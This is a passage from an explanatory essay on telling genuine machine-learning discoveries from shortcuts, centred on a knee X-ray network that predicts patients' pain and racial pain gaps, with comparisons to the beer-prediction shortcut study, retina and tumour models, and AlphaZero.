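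The theorem may still not be the intended one. Somebody has to translate the problem from ordinary mathematics into Lean, and a small slip can change its meaning. For natural numbers in Lean, for example, 3 minus 5 is 0, so a careless subtraction could turn a deep conjecture into something trivial or false. A Google project had already translated 50 of the 68 problems, and Epoch had AI translate the other 18. Those translations had passed an initial review, but Epoch's staff say that they aren't Lean experts and that errors may exist. The tests in SWE-bench Pro had a similar weakness, because although a computer ran them impartially, people had written them for another purpose.

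A proof checker such as Lean also does not assess much of what mathematicians value, and it accepts a correct but clunky proof as readily as an elegant one. In a project described by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, human reviewers graded proofs by several AI systems. The mathematician Lauren Williams says that a few were correct and new, and differed significantly from the human authors' proofs. Others were correct but strange or clunky, and the reviewers asked for revisions to some proofs because their citations were inadequate.

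Epoch AI combines the two approaches for another set of unsolved problems, described in its *About FrontierMath* (2026). A program checks each solution that an AI system submits, and Epoch records the result on the problem's page. Epoch adds the solution to the headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

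## Telling a discovery from a shortcut

If a decision strategy counts as correct only when experts expect it, no model can be shown to outperform the experts. Let $E$ be the experts' answer to a case, $M$ the model's answer and $Y$ the truth. Scoring the model against the experts measures $P(M = E)$. The experts get a perfect score by definition, so a model can at best tie with them. A model improves on the experts only when $M = Y$ and $E \neq Y$. In those cases $M \neq E$, so every improvement counts as an error.

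To tell a discovery from a shortcut, developers need evidence that depends neither on the experts' opinion nor on the collection in which the model found the pattern. If an expert's approval made a strategy valid, the expert could never object to a valid one. Accuracy on the test data can't be the standard either, because the copyright tag would then be a correct way to recognise horses, and no accurate strategy would count as a shortcut.

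### Pain that the X-ray grade misses

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. The grade is a poor guide to pain. Some people with grade 0 are in severe pain, and some with grade 4 feel none. In the United States, Black patients also report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The cause might lie outside the knee, in stress for example, or the grade might miss some of the damage. Kellgren and Lawrence developed the scale decades ago in white British populations.

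In 2021, researchers tested the second explanation by training a network to predict patients' own reports of pain instead of radiologists' grades. They used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of people with or at risk of knee osteoarthritis. The data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. Patients had rated their pain on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (none). The researchers set aside 1,295 patients and did not analyse their data until the training procedure was settled.

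The radiologists' knowledge still played a part in training. For each knee, the network minimised

$$(Y - \hat Y)^2 + \lambda \sum_j (C_j - \hat C_j)^2,$$

where $Y$ is the pain score and the $C_j$ are 19 features that radiologists had graded, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. The second term pushed the network towards features that mean something medically. The experts were therefore a source of information but not the standard.

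To measure the racial gap, the team fitted the regression

$$\text{pain} = a + bG + cS,$$

where $G$ is 1 for Black patients and 0 for others, and $S$ is a measure of how bad the knee looks. The coefficient $b$ is the gap that remains between patients whose knees look equally bad.

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap (points) | Share of gap accounted for | Variance in pain explained |
|---|---|---|---|
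| None | 10.6 | – | – |
| Kellgren–Lawrence grade | 9.7 | 9% | 0.10 |
| Network's score | 6.1 | 43% | 0.16 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two shares were 3 to 16 per cent and 33 to 56 per cent. The network's score also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32 per cent against 16) and by education (30 against 8). It still predicted individual pain poorly, leaving 84 per cent of the variance unexplained. A weak predictor can account for a large part of a gap between group averages because most individual differences cancel out in the averages.

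Whether the score reflects damage to the knee matters because surgeons are more likely to offer a knee replacement to patients with a high grade. In a simulation, replacing the grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that were potentially eligible from 11 to 22 per cent. The team called this analysis speculative and said they could not tell which features of the knee the network was using. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, point out that the team places the source of the gap inside the knee without giving a causal explanation.

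### Beer and refried beans

In November 2024, researchers at Dartmouth Health published a warning in *Scientific Reports* based on X-rays from the same collection. They trained ResNet18 networks, the design the pain study used, to predict from a knee X-ray whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where 0.5 is chance.

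A network could predict from a knee X-ray whether a patient eats beans, even though beans don't visibly affect the knee. The X-ray can contain clues to where and when it was taken, and to the patient's sex and weight, any of which may be linked to diet. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had already trained a network to identify the clinical centre an X-ray came from with over 95 per cent accuracy. Patients and their outcomes differed between centres, so recognising the centre could help a network predict the outcome.

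Removing the clues one at a time didn't solve the problem. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, a model prevented from using one clue would learn another it had previously ignored. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, concluded that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when people use such models to discover new patterns in medicine.

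Hill and his colleague Peter Schilling had made such a claim themselves. Hill, Byrum and colleagues trained their own pain network on these X-rays for *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (2023). They cropped each image to a 140-millimetre square around the joint, partly to remove marks specific to each site, and the network still explained 0.14 of the variance in pain. They reported that it flagged 56 per cent of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. But they gave no false-alarm rate for grade 0 knees, so this figure doesn't show that the network did better than flagging 56 per cent of those knees at random.

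The beer study shows that a model's ability to predict something from a knee X-ray, even fairly well, is weak evidence that the cause is in the knee. It doesn't show that either pain network relied on shortcuts, and it notes that a model that can learn a cue doesn't necessarily use it when trained for another task.

### Which checks answer the worry

The team that built the 2021 network had anticipated much of this and ran several checks. The coefficient in the table is $c$ from the regression above. It was 0.94 when the score was the only predictor.

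| Check | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train at four of the five sites, test at the fifth | Explained 0.13 of the variance (the grade: 0.10) and 31% of the racial gap (the grade: 7%) | Shortcuts that all five sites share |
| Control for site, visit, age, sex, weight, injuries, smoking, drinking and other facts | Coefficient fell to 0.77 | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Cover parts of the image and see how the score changes | The joint and its surroundings mattered most | Which property of the joint mattered |
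| Control for race, income and education | Coefficient fell to 0.83 | A network that uses race alongside other features |

Networks can identify the clinical centre, so a network could predict pain by learning to recognise four centres and how much pain their patients report. That shortcut would not help at a centre the network has never seen, which makes the test at a fifth site the best answer to this concern. When tested within each site, the original network explained an average of 0.14 of the variance, so little of its performance came from recognising sites. However, all five sites belonged to one study with a common protocol.

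The heatmaps are much weaker evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) notes that the network trained to predict bean avoidance also came with saliency maps, which were spurious. *Mask of Truth* (2025) found that a model analysing photographs of the eye could focus on the correct region without using the correct feature. Similarly, a model that focuses on a joint could be using what the joint shows of the patient's age, sex or weight.

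Two other results support the pain network. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. The score also predicted which knees' Kellgren–Lawrence grades would worsen, though the effect was small. A quirk of the X-ray machine seems unlikely to explain these results.

The team also tested whether the network had just found a better way to combine features that radiologists already grade. Those features explained 73 per cent of the variance in the network's score, but the score's coefficient barely changed when the team controlled for them. However, radiologists had graded most of these features only in people who developed visible osteoarthritis, and the team set the values to zero for everyone else. The comparison is therefore weakest for patients in pain whose X-rays look healthy, the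 people the network is supposed to help.

### Could the network be recognising race?

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes a study in which networks recognised patients' race very accurately from chest X-rays and other scans. If the pain network could also recognise race from knee X-rays, it might simply have learned that Black patients report more pain.

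The team replied that the score still predicted pain after controlling for race, and predicted it better than the grade did within every racial and socioeconomic group. So the network isn't recognising race alone, but it could still be using race as well as real damage, and that could distort the main result.

In the regression, the total gap splits exactly into two parts,

$$10.6 = b + c\,\Delta,$$

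where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores. For the network, $b$ is 6.1, so $c\,\Delta$ is 4.5. Now suppose that knee damage $K$ is equally common in both groups, and that Black patients report 10.6 points more pain for reasons that have nothing to do with the knee. A network that can detect both damage and race would predict pain best with the score $S = K + 10.6\,G$. The regression would then give $c = 1$ and $b = 0$. The score would seem to account for the whole gap even though none of it lay in the knee, and it would still predict pain within each group because it contains $K$.

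Another experiment in the same study comes closer to an answer. The team retrained the network without any Black patients to test whether diverse training data mattered. This network could not learn how race relates to pain, but it still accounted for about 20 per cent of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on diverse sets of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The team took the difference to mean that diverse data had helped the network learn signs of damage, but learning to recognise race would produce the same difference. So the objection does not apply to about half of the headline result, and either explanation could account for the other half.

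### Other patients and other methods

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on an independent group of patients. The closest studies each cover part of it.

*Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* (Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) compared expert readers' grades for 36 features with a program's measurements of bone shape and texture, using data on 2,756 people from a separate American collection, the Multicentre Osteoarthritis Study. For people who answered a question about frequent pain the same way three times, the expert grades had an AUC of 0.739 and the best automated model 0.731. Combining the two gave 0.756, an improvement that was not statistically significant.

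This is some evidence against the idea that X-rays contain a lot of information about pain that experts overlook. But the study came before the pain network, didn't examine racial gaps, and used an older method, random forests applied to predefined measurements, which may miss what a deep network can find. It does show how much the measure of pain matters. When the researchers used a single answer instead of three consistent ones, the AUC of the expert grades fell to between 0.628 and 0.667. Some of that difference arises because the stricter definition leaves out people with inconsistent answers, who are harder to classify.

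Two studies used data from patients of Emory University's health system. Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, trained several networks on 33,138 knee images from 17,157 patients. The networks' predictions were off by an average of about 2 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The abstract doesn't include the error from guessing the average score for everyone, or from using radiologists' grades, so it is hard to tell how much the networks had learned.

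*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) sorted 20,030 Emory patients into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. In the group whose pain was out of proportion to their X-rays, 54 per cent of patients were Black, compared with about 30 per cent in the other two. The result confirms that the mismatch between grade and pain exists in ordinary hospital patients. The study can't show whether the missing cause is in the knee, because the researchers didn't look for new features in the images.

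Chang, Felson and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of knee pain from MR imaging using a convolutional Siamese network*, took an approach that avoids many of these problems. They compared the two knees of people who had frequent pain in only one of them, using MRI scans. Suppose the pain in knee $k$ of person $i$ is

$$\text{pain}_{ik} = c\,s_{ik} + u_i + e_{ik},$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the damage to that knee, $u_i$ covers everything about the person that affects both knees equally, and $e_{ik}$ is noise. Subtracting one knee from the other removes $u_i$. Race, income, clinic, diet and a tendency to give high pain ratings all drop out, including anything that nobody thought to record. A person's taste for beer can't reveal which knee hurts.

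The network reached an AUC of 0.81. In about 86 per cent of the correctly predicted cases, a radiologist found effusion-synovitis (fluid and inflammation in the joint) in the regions most associated with pain. This is a plausible cause of pain, though the figure would mean more alongside the rate in pain-free knees. The same comparison of left and right knees would be a good test of the X-ray network, but it couldn't explain the racial gap, because comparing one person's knees removes race along with everything else the knees share.

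### Eyes, tumours and chess

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina and found that it could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. The records of patients' sex didn't depend on any doctor's reading of the photographs, so the circularity doesn't arise. The test photographs came from the same two sources as the training photographs, but a shortcut would have had to separate men from women in both. The result is therefore good evidence of a real difference, though it doesn't show what the difference is.

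A real pattern can still be a confounder. The same work predicted age, smoking, blood pressure and future heart attacks from images of the retina. A network that can tell from the image that a patient is an older male smoker can predict heart attacks quite well without detecting any disease in his blood vessels. To find out what the image adds to the facts already in the patient's file, a hospital has to compare the network with a formula that uses those facts.

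Andrew Beck and colleagues reported a more useful discovery in 2011. Pathologists grade breast tumours mainly by looking at the cancer cells. Beck's team used a program to measure 6,642 features of the tissue, including the stroma, the connective tissue around the cancer cells. They then trained a model to predict patients' survival instead of pathologists' grades. Features of the stroma were among the best predictors. The model, trained on patients from the Netherlands, also predicted survival in a separate group from Vancouver, after allowing for the factors doctors already used.

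Because people had defined each measurement in advance, the researchers could see which ones mattered. Pathologists could then look at the stroma and biologists could investigate its role, which nobody could do with the unnamed features in the knee X-rays. But the program could find only patterns that its measurements captured.

In chess, wins against experts can demonstrate that a model's knowledge exceeds theirs. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for concepts that might explain its moves. They kept those that a second network could learn from examples and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles.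 All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

This suggests that experts can learn from a model's strategy even when nobody has put it into words. But the puzzles counted AlphaZero's own move as the correct answer, so they measured agreement with the model, much as a medical test can measure agreement with doctors. The grandmasters may also have become used to AlphaZero's style without understanding the concepts. The evidence that the moves were good came from AlphaZero's games, and the study didn't test whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

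### Tests that can settle a disagreement

A shortcut can pass any one of the tests these cases suggest, so it matters how different the tests are. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the surprising features that models use is a real discovery, and that a discovery passes a given test 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut 30 per cent. Passing one test raises the chance that the feature is a discovery from 5 to 14 per cent. Passing three raises it to 59 per cent if the tests are independent, but if they always gave the same result, the chance would stay at 14 per cent. Tests at three hospitals that use the same equipment are close to the second case.

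If a pattern holds at a new hospital with different equipment and patients, it probably isn't a shortcut that depends on the original equipment or patient mix. Shortcuts that the hospitals share will still work, as some did when DeGrave and colleagues tested their COVID-19 classifiers in Spain. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) cites a case in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly. If other hospitals also send patients with suspected fractures to a particular scanner, a test there might not reveal the problem. A pattern that fails at the new hospital may still be valid, because the feature may be hard to see in lower-quality images.

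**Removing or altering a feature** shows whether the model uses it. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a program that adds signs of a disease to a normal chest X-ray. The researchers then measure how the model's predictions for other diseases change. If adding fluid in the lungs raises the predicted chance of pneumonia, the model treats fluid as a sign of pneumonia. The altered images can't show whether it should. The test also requires somebody to name the feature. Otherwise, developers can only cover regions of the image. If a network that predicts pain did just as well with the joint covered, that would be strong evidence of a shortcut, but if it did worse, they would know only that something in that region mattered.

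**Controlling for known confounders.** Developers can add suspected confounders to a regression, or compare patients who match on them. Both methods cover only the confounders that developers have thought of and recorded accurately. They can also remove part of the signal. Heavier people tend to have more damaged knees, so controlling for weight removes some of the effect of real damage. The pain network's coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.77, which could reflect either less confounding or a loss of signal. Where the data allow, comparing the same person's two knees is better, because developers don't need to list the confounders that affect both.

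**Outcomes that no expert graded**, such as pain, survival and the result of a chess game, can show that experts are missing something. But they don't distinguish a discovery from a shortcut, as the beer network illustrates, and they may depend on treatment, as deaths among asthmatic patients with pneumonia did. They can also be noisy. Hill and colleagues report that the smallest detectable change in a patient's pain score is at least 20 points, about twice the racial gap. Averages over many patients can still be precise, but no model could predict individual scores closely.

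An explanation of how the feature relates to the outcome gives a reason to expect the link to hold elsewhere, but it is easy to invent one after a pattern is found. Someone who saw only the heatmaps of the bean network might have come up with a theory about diet and cartilage. A proposed mechanism is more convincing if it leads to a new prediction that turns out to be right. For instance, if inflammation explains a network's pain score, reducing the inflammation should lower both the pain and the score. Health Imaging reports a similar point from the Dartmouth researchers, who say that deep learning was designed for prediction and not for testing hypotheses.

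**Experts learning the cue.** If radiologists could learn to see what the pain network responds to, and predict pain better in new patients without its help, the cue would no longer be peculiar to one network. They could also describe it, look for it in other scans and notice when it made no sense. But people can learn shortcuts too. Anyone could learn in a minute to identify the horse pictures by their copyright tags. The new cases should therefore come from a different source, and the predictions should be checked against an outcome. If the experts fail to learn the cue, that is little evidence against it, because it may be too faint for the human eye.

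Only a prospective trial can show whether acting on the model's score helps patients. For the knee network, researchers could take patients who have severe pain but a low X-ray grade and randomly assign them to a knee replacement or to other treatment. If the score detects damage that surgery can fix, patients with high scores should benefit more from the operation than patients with low scores.

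If pain scores vary as much as in the original data, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points, such a trial would need about 80 patients to detect a 10-point benefit from surgery with 80 per cent power. It would need about 330 to detect that the benefit is 10 points larger for patients with high scores, because the researchers would have to compare two differences. Patients would also know whether they had had the operation, which can affect how they rate their pain. Nobody appears to have run this trial. Until somebody does, how much evidence a surgeon should want depends on the harm from each kind of mistake, as in the earlier break-even calculation. An unnecessary knee replacement can't be undone, whereas a patient who waits can still have one later, but will be in pain in the meantime.
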